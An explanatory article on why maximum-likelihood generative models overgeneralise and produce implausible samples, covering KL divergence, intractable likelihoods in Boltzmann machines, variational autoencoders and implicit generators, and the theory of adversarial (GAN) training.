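# Why maximum-likelihood generative models produce implausible samples, and how adversarial training came in response

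## What does it mean to train a generative model by maximum likelihood?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or passages of text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Most such models learn by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, which means adjusting the model to make the probability it gives the examples as high as possible. The resulting models sometimes produce things that look like nothing in the collection.

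One such output is a picture of a man holding a banana, with an extra finger on his left hand. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, use it to test whether other AI systems can spot such defects. Most of their defective images come from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2. They picked 356 by hand from about 13,000 pictures, so the collection shows what the errors look like but not how often they occur. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, measured error rates for somewhat older models. They ran 500 prompts designed to test human anatomy and had another AI model judge the results. The judge found an error in 41.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev and in 87.3% of those from SDXL. It agreed with human judges in 82% of cases. Many of the prompts were deliberately awkward, so ordinary use would give different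 figures.

Text can go wrong in a similar way. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the language model GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they drew each next word directly from the model's probabilities, the result was a passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that included the line "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'" Many newer models are sturdier. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen fairly small ones at several temperatures. Temperature reshapes a model's probabilities before each draw. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, and higher values make improbable words more likely to be drawn. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on a multiple-choice exam,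 mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. Part of that loss comes from the distortion at 1.3 rather than from the models' own probabilities. For models that kept their accuracy, discarding the improbable words before the draw brought no gain at 0.7 or 1.0.

One explanation for implausible samples is that maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to real examples, but only indirectly for giving probability to things that never occur. A separate problem is that the likelihood takes too long to calculate for many models. Adversarial training, introduced in 2014, doesn't use a likelihood. Instead, one network produces samples while a second learns to tell them from real data.

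### Distributions, densities and samples

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Let P be the data distribution, the unknown distribution that the training examples come from, and Q the model distribution, which the model has learned. For text, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes P as the relative frequency of each passage among all passages of the same length. An ungrammatical sentence therefore has a small but nonzero probability under P, and a high probability means that a passage is typical, not necessarily correct.

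When the possible outputs can be listed, as with strings of words or images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, each output x has a probability Q(x) between 0 and 1, and all the probabilities add up to 1. When outputs vary continuously, any exact value usually has probability zero, so the model assigns a density instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Integrating a density over a region gives a probability, but the density itself can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a density of about 8 at its peak, but the probability of landing within 0.001 of the peak is about 0.016. A sample is one output drawn at random from the distribution, such as a picture or a paragraph.

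A model may be able to draw samples without being able to compute Q(x) for a given x, or the reverse. In *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, Tewari (2025) reviews examples of both from learning theory. Passing random bits through a simple circuit of OR gates quickly produces samples, but no efficient method can compute the probability of a particular output unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. For another distribution, built using cryptography, the probabilities are easy to compute, but drawing a new sample appears to require a secret key.

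Distributions over images or text usually have many modes. A mode here is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability, such as one kind of image. Statisticians also use the word for the single most probable output, which can be quite untypical. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs in only about 3 of every 100,000 attempts.

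Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) give "implausible" a precise meaning in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They call an output x a hallucination if P(x) is below some vanishingly small threshold. Applying this definition requires knowing P, so they created a dataset. Each image has three columns, which can hold a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively, and each shape appears with probability one half. No image contains the same shape twice, but a model trained on these images drew a small fraction with a repeated shape. For photographs and prose, nobody knows P, so people or automated judges have to decide what counts as implausible. A model that gives substantial probability to outputs that are very unlikely under P is said to overgeneralise.

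### The likelihood and the KL divergence

Suppose that the training set consists of m examples x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, drawn independently from P. The likelihood of the dataset is the probability that the model gives to all of them together:

Q(x₁) × Q(x₂) × … × Q(xₘ)

For continuous data, densities take the place of probabilities. Q depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large language model has billions. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make this product as large as possible. In practice one maximises its logarithm:

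log Q(x₁) + log Q(x₂) + … + log Q(xₘ)

Taking the logarithm of the likelihood doesn't change which parameters are best, because the logarithm increases everywhere. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, prefers the resulting sum because it has simpler derivatives than a product, and because a product of many small numbers can underflow to zero on a computer. A thousand examples with probability 0.01 each have a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can hold.

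Goodfellow pictures each training example as pushing up the model's probability at its own location. Since the total must remain 1, raising the probability in one place lowers it somewhere else. The log-likelihood has no term for outputs missing from the training set, so their probability falls only when the training examples push it up elsewhere.

The same procedure has a second description, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. The forward KL is the average, over real data, of log P minus log Q:

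KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log P(x) − Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The sums run over all possible outputs. The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when P and Q are the same. Its first sum does not involve the model, so training cannot change it. Making the divergence small therefore means making the second sum large, and that sum is the average of log Q over real data. The training set supplies an estimate of it:

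Σ P(x) log Q(x) ≈ (1/m) × [log Q(x₁) + … + log Q(xₘ)]

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood divided by m, so maximising the likelihood minimises KL(P||Q), apart from finite-sample error.

Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/m on each of the m training examples. For discrete data, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising KL(P̂||Q), and the perfect solution is P̂ itself, a model that could only repeat its training examples. The form of the model works against this outcome, as Aboulalaâ explains for text. A neural network represents similar contexts in similar ways, so an observation in one context also shifts its predictions in contexts that the training set lacks.

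Another reason to use the logarithm is that, as Aboulalaâ notes, it is the only score, up to rescaling, that is both strictly proper and local. A forecaster can maximise a strictly proper score on average only by reporting the true distribution. A local score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Locality keeps the computation simple, but it also means that the score for each example does not depend on how the model distributed the remaining probability.

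Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, KL(Q||P), which is the average over the model's own samples of log Q minus log P. An example with two outcomes, A and B, shows that the directions differ. Let the data have P(A) = 0.99 and P(B) = 0.01, and let the model give each outcome 0.5. With natural logarithms:

KL(P||Q) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

KL(Q||P) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

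This model produces the rare outcome B half the time, and the reverse KL is two and a half times the forward KL. If the roles are exchanged, so that the data split evenly and the model gives B a probability of only 0.01, the model nearly omits half of the data. The forward KL is then larger, at 1.61 against 0.64 for the reverse. If B never occurs in the data but the model still produces it half the time, the forward KL is only 0.69, while the reverse KL is infinite. The argument that maximum likelihood leads to overgeneralisation starts from this asymmetry. One cannot simply minimise the reverse KL instead, because it requires log P at the model's own samples, and P is unknown.

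### Consistency and misspecification

Under mild technical conditions, maximum likelihood is consistent, meaning that if some setting of the parameters makes Q equal to P, the model converges to P as the training set grows without limit. This follows from the derivation above, because with unlimited data the method minimises KL(P||Q), which is zero only when Q = P. The reverse KL is also minimised there, so with a correct model and enough data, both directions lead to the same answer. A model that reached P would produce odd outputs exactly as often as they occur in the data.

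The guarantee covers the distribution Q but not the parameters, since rearranging a network's units can change the parameters without changing Q. It also holds only if training finds the best parameters. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples, and these steps are not guaranteed to reach the best parameters.

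A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the data distribution. Consistency then fails, and however much data one collects, the maximum-likelihood model approaches whichever available distribution has the smallest KL(P||Q). In Goodfellow's illustration, the data form two separate humps and the model is a single bell curve. The best fit by forward KL covers both humps and the gap between them. Aboulalaâ treats language models as generally misspecified.

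Even so, we can't tell what caused an implausible sample from the sample alone, because real models also have limited data and imperfect training. When Aithal and colleagues trained a model on numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, some of its samples fell between the curves, where the data had almost no probability. The share of such samples shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that a shortage of data caused part of the error.

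### The main families of models

Autoregressive models produce an output one element at a time. They compute its likelihood exactly by multiplying the probabilities of each element given the ones before it. Nearly all large language models are autoregressive, with words or pieces of words as the elements.

A latent-variable model draws an unobserved random input z, the latent variable, from a simple distribution and uses a network to build an output x from it. The probability of x, called the marginal likelihood, is the integral ∫ Q(x|z) Q(z) dz over all values of z. This integral is generally intractable (Ruthotto and Haber, 2021, *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling*), so the variational autoencoder, a widely used model of this type, maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

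Normalizing flows also turn simple noise z into an output, but through an invertible function f, so that exactly one z lies behind each x. If π is the density of the noise, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of the output:

Q(x) = π(f⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f⁻¹ at x, and its determinant corrects for how the function stretches or squeezes space. A drawback of requiring invertibility is that z must have as many dimensions as x.

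Energy-based models assign each output x a number E(x), called its energy, and set its probability to Q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible outputs. Boltzmann machines, an early example, rely on Markov chains for both training and sampling. These chains repeatedly change an output at random until it resembles a draw from Q.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real examples and fits a network to predict that noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The training objective derives from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but Tewari explains that the commonly used version drops the bound's weights for different noise levels.

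## Why can the likelihood of many generative models not be computed?

Maximum likelihood training needs log Q(x) for each training example, or at least its gradient with respect to the parameters. This takes simple arithmetic for an autoregressive model, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a Boltzmann machine, a variational autoencoder or the generator in adversarial training at a realistic size.

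This computational difficulty is separate from overgeneralisation. The single bell curve that covers the gap between two humps overgeneralises, yet its density can be computed on a pocket calculator. GPT-2, which produced the odd passage about unicorns, also gives an exact probability for every text. Conversely, if the data came from a circuit of OR gates like Tewari's, an exact copy of that circuit would generate plausible samples, even though its probabilities are intractable.

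### The partition function

In an energy-based model, the energy E(x) of one image is often quick to compute, but the likelihood is hard to compute because it also depends on the partition function Z, a normalising sum with a term for every possible output.

A restricted Boltzmann machine shows how large this sum becomes. It has visible units v, one per pixel, and hidden units h, which are latent variables. Each unit is either 0 or 1, and connections run only between the two layers. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, trained several such machines on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The energy is

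E(v, h) = − Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ

where the weights W and the biases a and b are the parameters. The probability of an image sums over all settings of the hidden units, and Z sums over the visible units as well:

Q(v) = (1/Z) Σₕ exp(−E(v, h))

Z = Σᵥ Σₕ exp(−E(v, h))

With 500 hidden units, v and h together have 1,284 binary entries, so Z has 2¹²⁸⁴ terms, or about 3 × 10³⁸⁶. A shortcut helps a little. Once h is fixed, the visible units no longer interact, and the sum over v turns into a product of 784 factors:

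Z = Σₕ exp(Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ) × Πᵢ (1 + exp(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ))

That still leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ terms, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A computer handling 10¹⁸ terms per second would need more than 10¹³² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. With 25 hidden units, the sum has only 34 million terms, and Salakhutdinov and Murray calculated Z exactly for machines of that size.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, proved that no algorithm can efficiently avoid the sum in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a machine with n visible units, even estimating Q(v) to within a factor of e^(Kn) is too hard in the worst case, for any constant K. The numerator Σₕ exp(−E(v, h)) is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies entirely in Z. Their proof allows very large weights, however, and a trained machine may be more manageable.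 Salakhutdinov and Murray used annealed importance sampling to obtain apparently accurate estimates of Z for machines with 500 hidden units in about ten minutes each. That is fast enough to evaluate a finished model but too slow for training, where Z changes after every update.

### Training without the partition function

Training does not need Z itself, only the way log Z changes with the parameters. For a single weight the derivative of the log-likelihood is

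∂ log Q(v)/∂Wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with v fixed at the training image − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ over the model's own samples

where the angle brackets denote averages. The first average raises the probability of the training image and is easy to compute. The second lowers the probability of whatever the model currently produces, and it requires samples from Q.

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces approximate samples. In each round, the program switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the visible units, then redraws the visible units given the hidden ones. Goodfellow points out that the chain can take a very long time to produce a fair sample from Q, and that there is no clear test for whether it has run long enough. If the distribution has well-separated modes, the chain may get stuck in one of them.

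Contrastive divergence reduces computation by starting each chain at a training image and stopping after T rounds, often only one. Maximum likelihood corresponds to letting T grow without limit. Salakhutdinov and Murray measured the effect of this shortcut on machines with 500 hidden units. With T = 1, the average log-probability of a test image was about −125.5 nats (units of natural logarithm). With T = 3 it was −105.5, and when they gradually raised T from 1 to 25 during training it reached −86.3. The last machine is 39 nats above the first, so it gives a typical test image about 10¹⁷ times the probability. Salakhutdinov and Murray conclude that the common one-round version is a poor substitute for maximum likelihood. A short chain also stays close to the training images, so it may never reach a distant region where the model has wrongly placed probability.

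Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, describe two alternatives that do without Markov chains. Score matching uses the slope of log Q with respect to the output x rather than the parameters. Because Z is the same for every x, it drops out:

s(x) = ∇ₓ log Q(x) = −∇ₓE(x)

The aim is to make this slope, called the score, agree with the slope of log P. Nobody knows P, but integration by parts removes it from the objective, which becomes the average over real data of

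½‖s(x)‖² + Σᵢ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ

The last sum needs second derivatives of the energy, one for each dimension of x, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Diffusion models reduce this computation with a variant based on predicting added noise. Score matching in its basic form also needs continuous data, and it is largely insensitive to how probability is divided between two distant clusters of data. The slope of the log-density near each cluster hardly depends on how much probability the other holds, so a model that splits the probability evenly can have almost as low a loss as one that splits it nine to one.

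Noise-contrastive estimation turns the problem into classification. One mixes real examples with an equal number of samples from a noise distribution N, whose density is known, and writes the model as Q(x) = exp(−E(x) − c), where c is an ordinary trainable number standing in for log Z. The model then acts as its own classifier, since the probability that x is real rather than noise is

Q(x) / (Q(x) + N(x))

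Maximum likelihood could not learn c this way, because lowering c would raise the apparent probability of every training example without limit. When the model must distinguish data from noise, setting c too low also makes noise look real, which worsens the classification. With enough data and a flexible enough model, c settles at log Z.

However, the noise distribution stays fixed. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) observe in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced adversarial training, that this slows learning dramatically once the model has roughly captured even a few of the variables. By then the model can already distinguish most noise from data, so it learns little from the remaining examples. They add that both alternatives need a formula for the probability up to the constant Z. Models with several layers of latent variables, such as deep Boltzmann machines, often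 have no such formula.

### The marginal likelihood

In a latent-variable model, the marginal likelihood of an image x is hard to compute because it is an integral, ∫ Q(x|z) Q(z) dz, over every z that might have produced x. The integral can be estimated by drawing many values z₁, …, zₙ from the prior Q(z), which is easy to sample, and averaging Q(x|z) over them. This estimate is correct in expectation, but with a realistic number of draws it is usually far too low.

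*Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) uses a handwritten 2 to show why estimating the likelihood by sampling z is impractical. A network g turns z into an image g(z), and Q(x|z) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on g(z) with standard deviation σ in each pixel. Each draw's contribution is then proportional to exp(−‖x − g(z)‖²/2σ²), where x is the target image. An image that does not look much like a 2 is at a squared distance of only 0.0387 from the target, while the target shifted half a pixel down and to the right is at 0.2693. A σ small enough to cut the weight of the bad image by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, also cuts the weight of the shifted 2 by a factor of roughly 10³⁰. Even a good model of digits would therefore have to produce many thousands of them before one matched the target closely enough to contribute noticeably.

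The number of draws needed grows quickly with the dimension of z. If a share s of the latent values explains an image, it takes about 1/s draws to find one. Suppose z has 50 independent coordinates, and the image narrows each to a tenth of its range under the prior. Then s is (1/10)⁵⁰, and the average needs about 10⁵⁰ draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general version of this estimate. Let Q(z|x) be the posterior, the distribution of latent values that could have produced x. Under fairly broad conditions, the number of draws from the prior that is both necessary and sufficient is about

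exp(KL(Q(z|x) || Q(z)))

In the example, each coordinate contributes ln 10 to the divergence, so the formula again gives 10⁵⁰. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same threshold to simulating rare events. It also gives a case where the estimate has infinite variance but the threshold is finite, so the usual advice to judge such an average by its variance can mislead.

Averaging over random draws from the prior can badly underestimate the likelihood of a trained network. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder with 50 latent dimensions on MNIST. A million draws from the prior gave an average log-density of 351 nats for test images, against 991 from annealed importance sampling. (A log-density can be positive because a density can exceed 1.) The 640-nat difference is a factor of about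 10²⁷⁸ for a typical image. The estimate is so low because the draws that would raise it to the right value are rare, and almost every run misses them. More computing power does not help much. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) still treats the integral as intractable for complex networks and estimates it with long Markov chains.

### The variational lower bound

Sampling from the prior wastes nearly all draws on latent values unrelated to the image x. A variational autoencoder therefore trains a second network, the encoder, which takes x as input and outputs a distribution R(z|x) concentrated on values of z that are likely to have produced x. Ideally, R(z|x) would equal the posterior Q(z|x), but computing the posterior requires the likelihood Q(x), which cannot be computed.

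The derivation starts from the divergence between the two, with E_R denoting an average over z drawn from R(z|x):

KL(R(z|x) || Q(z|x)) = E_R[log R(z|x) − log Q(z|x)]

Bayes' rule gives Q(z|x) = Q(x|z)Q(z)/Q(x). Substituting this, and taking log Q(x) out of the average because it does not depend on z, gives

KL(R(z|x) || Q(z|x)) = E_R[log R(z|x) − log Q(x|z) − log Q(z)] + log Q(x)

The terms with R(z|x) and Q(z) form another KL divergence, so the equation rearranges to

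log Q(x) − KL(R(z|x) || Q(z|x)) = E_R[log Q(x|z)] − KL(R(z|x) || Q(z))

A KL divergence is never negative. The right-hand side therefore cannot exceed log Q(x), and it is the variational lower bound.

Both of its terms are easy to handle. The first measures how well the model reconstructs x from the encoder's proposals, and a single draw of z per training step is enough to estimate it. If R is a Gaussian with means μₖ and standard deviations σₖ, one can write each coordinate as zₖ = μₖ + σₖε, with ε a standard random number, so that gradients pass through the draw to the encoder. The second term keeps the proposals close to the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior it has the exact value

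½ Σₖ (σₖ² + μₖ² − 1 − log σₖ²)

The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by KL(R(z|x) || Q(z|x)). Wu and colleagues tested a tighter version that averages over many of the encoder's proposals. For their network with 50 latent dimensions, it gave 826 nats, much higher than the 351 from the prior but still well below 991.

The gap also affects what the model learns. Training can raise the bound by fitting the data better, or by changing the model so that its posteriors are easier for the encoder to match. *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows that these can conflict, using points arranged in a figure eight. The curve crosses itself at the centre, where latent values below −3 and above 3 map to nearly the same point. The posterior there has two widely separated peaks, which no single Gaussian can match. The trained autoencoder reproduced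 the data distribution less accurately in exchange for simpler posteriors. Goodfellow notes that an encoder or prior that is too weak can cause the model to learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. More flexible encoders and priors narrow the gap.

### Generators without a density

Some models have no likelihood to approximate. For example, a network g might turn a 100-dimensional z directly into a 784-dimensional image, with no noise added at the end. Its possible outputs then lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside the 784-dimensional space of images. This surface has zero volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. All of the probability lies on the surface, so the density is infinite there and zero everywhere else.

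A training image will almost never lie exactly on this surface, so its density is almost always zero and its log-likelihood minus infinity. As *How can we train generative models when we cannot calculate a gradient* explains, a small change to the parameters usually leaves the log-likelihood at minus infinity, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The variational autoencoder avoids this problem because the Gaussian in Q(x|z) spreads density around the surface.

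One can add such noise to any generator, and Wu and colleagues used it to assign likelihoods to adversarially trained networks. The resulting likelihood depends on the chosen σ, and fitting a noisy model to clean data generally changes which distribution fits best. *How can we train generative models when we cannot calculate a gradient* corrects this mismatch by adding the same noise to the data and the model. If two distributions each consist of a single point, at u and w, the KL divergence between them is infinite unless the points coincide. With Gaussian noise on both, it becomes ‖u − w‖²/2σ², which shrinks smoothly to zero as the points approach each other. The noisy model's likelihood still contains an integral over z, so training the model again relies on the variational bound.

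Giving z as many dimensions as x may produce a proper density, but usually not one that anybody can evaluate. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, write it as

Q(x) = ∂/∂x₁ … ∂/∂x_d ∫ Q(z) dz, over all z with g(z) ≤ x in every coordinate

The likelihood of an image x with d pixels is found by taking the probability that no pixel of a sample is brighter than the corresponding pixel of x, and differentiating it once with respect to each of the d pixels. That probability is an integral, and Li and Malik (2018) warn in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the region of integration may break up into exponentially many separate pieces.

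Generating many images and counting how many land near x does not work either. The thesis *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) uses this kind of counting to illustrate why density estimation is so hard in high dimensions. If samples are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube, even the largest ball that fits inside it contains only about 2 in every 10⁷⁰ of them.

### Models designed for exact likelihoods

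One can restrict the model so that its likelihood can be computed exactly, instead of approximating it. In an autoregressive model, the probability of an example is a product with one factor per element, and each factor only has to sum to 1 over that element's possible values. For 784 black-or-white pixels, this means 784 sums of two terms each, whereas a partition function over the same images has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, or about 10²³⁶. During training, the model can compute all the factors at once because the whole example is known, but it has to generate samples one element at a time. Goodfellow reports that WaveNet, a speech model from 2016, needed two minutes of computation to produce one second of audio.

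For normalizing flows, the determinant in the change-of-variables formula takes the most computation. For a general d × d matrix, the usual methods need on the order of d³ operations, or about 500 million for an MNIST image. Designers therefore choose functions whose matrix is triangular, so that the determinant is the product of the d diagonal entries. The function must also be invertible, and together these two conditions exclude many networks that would otherwise make good generators.

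### Explicit and implicit models

Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial arranges these approaches in a family tree. It first divides them into explicit density models, which define a formula for Q(x), and implicit density models, which define only a way to draw samples.

| Type of model | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, tractable | Compute the likelihood exactly | Autoregressive models, normalizing flows |
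| Explicit, intractable | Maximise a variational lower bound | Variational autoencoders |
| Explicit, intractable | Estimate gradients with Markov chains | Boltzmann machines |
| Implicit | Draw samples with a learned Markov chain | Generative stochastic networks |
| Implicit | Draw samples in a single step | Generators in adversarial training |

Explicit and implicit models overlap. Li and Malik count variational autoencoders and autoregressive models as both, since each has a density formula and a simple sampling procedure. An invertible network could serve as the generator in adversarial training and still have an exact likelihood. Goodfellow classifies adversarial networks as implicit because training uses only their samples.

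A model can also be trained toward maximum likelihood without computing any likelihood. Li and Malik generate a batch of samples, find the one nearest to each training example, and adjust the network to bring that sample closer, because a model with a high density at an example should often produce samples near it. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Their paper *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) therefore treats the choice of model and the choice of training objective as separate decisions.

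Statisticians had made much the same distinction decades earlier. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan trace it to a 1984 paper by Peter Diggle and Richard Gratton, who contrasted "prescribed" models, which have a stated likelihood, with "implicit" models, which exist only as a procedure for generating data. Scientists often have implicit models. A population geneticist can write a program that simulates mutation and inheritance over many generations, but computing the probability of a particular set of genomes would require summing over every possible family history. *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (2018) gives further examples from particle physics and epidemiology.

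Researchers in these fields developed likelihood-free inference, which fits a simulator by comparing its output with observations. Approximate Bayesian computation, for instance, runs the simulator with many parameter settings and keeps those whose results resemble the real data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan treat adversarial training as a form of likelihood-free inference. A classifier trained to separate real examples from simulated ones estimates the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) without computing either density.

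## How does adversarial training learn without a likelihood?

Adversarial training replaces the likelihood with a classifier, whose gradients show how to change the model's samples to look more like data. Goodfellow and colleagues called the method generative adversarial networks (GANs), and their reasons for it were mainly computational.

### The motives of the 2014 paper

The most striking successes of deep learning at the time were classifiers, which map an image or a recording to a label. They trained very well with backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients layer by layer, especially when they used piecewise linear units. A typical piecewise linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that generative models had lagged behind because maximum likelihood and related methods led to intractable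 calculations, and because generative models could not easily benefit from piecewise linear units.

Generative stochastic networks could already be trained with backpropagation and without an explicit likelihood. But they produce samples with a Markov chain, which feeds the network's output back into the network many times. Piecewise linear units have no upper limit, so their values can grow out of control in such a loop. A generator that produces an image in a single pass avoids this feedback because it doesn't need a Markov chain.

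The paper made "no claim" that its samples were better than those of existing methods, only that they were at least competitive with the better ones. It called the framework's advantages "primarily computational". It did mention blur, but as an objection to Markov chains rather than to maximum likelihood. It said that adversarial networks can represent very sharp distributions, whereas a Markov chain needs a somewhat blurry one to move between modes.

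### The two-player game

The generator g turns random noise z into a sample g(z). The discriminator D takes an input x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the data. Both networks share one objective:

V(D, g) = average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(g(z))) over noise

Training changes D to raise V and g to lower it, in a minimax game. V is a log-likelihood of the labels "real" and "generated", rather than of the images. A distribution over two labels is easy to normalise, so training avoids the huge sums and integrals of the previous section.

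The algorithm alternates between the networks:

1. Draw m noise vectors and turn them into samples, and draw m real examples. Adjust D slightly in the direction that raises V on this batch. Repeat k times.
2. Draw m new noise vectors and adjust g slightly in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(g(z))).

The original experiments used k = 1. In step 2, backpropagation carries the gradient from D's output back through the pixels of the generated image to the parameters of g. The generator never receives a training image, so everything it learns about the data comes through D. The gradient exists only if the generator's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so in this form the method cannot generate words or other discrete data.

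Training D to completion in every round would take too much computation, and D would overfit a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that D stays near its optimum without being fully trained each round, as long as g changes slowly. If g changes too much between updates of D, it may map many values of z to the same output, a form of mode collapse.

Unlike noise-contrastive estimation, adversarial training uses a separate network as the classifier, so the model does not need a density. The samples that the classifier must distinguish from data also improve during training, so the task stays hard enough to be informative.

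### The optimal discriminator

For discrete outcomes, the objective is

V = Σ P(x) log D(x) + Σ Q(x) log(1 − D(x))

If D can be any function, one can choose its value separately for each x. The derivative with respect to D(x) is P(x)/D(x) − Q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero at

D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is the maximum because both logarithms are concave. Rearranging gives D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) = P(x)/Q(x), so a well-trained discriminator provides an estimate of the density ratio. Goodfellow regards this way of estimating the ratio as the main difference from other deep generative models, which rely on lower bounds or Markov chains. The estimate can still be wrong if the discriminator overfits or underfits, as any classifier can.

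Substituting D* into the objective gives

V = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x))] + Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x))]

Let M = (P + Q)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Replacing P + Q by 2M takes log 2 out of each sum, which leaves

V = −log 4 + KL(P||M) + KL(Q||M) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(P, Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two KL terms. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and equals zero only when P = Q. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere.

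Suppose the data contain outcomes A and B, each with probability 0.5. The model assigns probability 0.4 to each of them and 0.2 to C, which never occurs in the data. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and B, and 0 for C. With natural logarithms, the generator's loss log(1 − D) is about −0.81 for a sample of A or B and 0 for a sample of C. Because the loss is higher for C, the gradient shifts probability away from it.

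Maximum likelihood gives no such signal, because C never appears among the training examples. A Boltzmann machine's likelihood gradient does use the model's own samples, but the term that lowers their probability applies to an A in the same way as to a C, whereas the discriminator compares each sample with the data.

### Weak gradients and the non-saturating loss

With the cost log(1 − D(g(z))), the generator learns most slowly at the start of training, when its samples are worst. Suppose D computes an unrestricted score a and converts it to a probability by D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to a is then −D. Early samples look nothing like the data, so D may be 0.001, which makes the gradient that reaches the generator tiny.

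Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D(g(z)) instead. Its derivative with respect to a is −(1 − D), or −0.999 in the same case, which is 999 times as strong. This non-saturating loss has a weak gradient only when D is close to 1, where the discriminator already accepts the samples as real. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) points out that the code for the original experiments used this loss, and that many later criticisms of "standard" GANs apply only to the minimax version.

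The change has a theoretical consequence. The two networks no longer share one objective, so the Jensen–Shannon result does not describe what the generator minimises. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that with an optimal discriminator the non-saturating gradient is that of

KL(Q||P) − 2 JSD(P, Q)

They considered the minus sign an apparent fault, since it seems to push the distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, resolved the puzzle by rearranging the terms. Written out as averages, the expression is

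E_Q[log Q/P] − E_P[log P/M] − E_Q[log Q/M] = E_Q[log M/P] + E_P[log M/P] = 2 KL(M||P)

This is an ordinary divergence, which is zero only when P = Q. Shannon and colleagues call KL(M||P) the softened reverse KL. The table below gives three divergences between the earlier data, where P(A) = P(B) = 0.5, and two faulty models.

| Model | Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | Jensen–Shannon (minimax loss) | Softened reverse KL (non-saturating loss) |
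|---|---|---|---|
| Adds C: A 0.4, B 0.4, C 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | infinite |
| Omits B: A 1, B 0, C 0 | infinite | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Maximum likelihood penalizes a model lightly for producing the impossible outcome C but severely for omitting B, and the non-saturating loss does the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite in both cases. For the model that adds C, it is even smaller than the forward KL, so only its mild penalty for omitting B distinguishes it from maximum likelihood.

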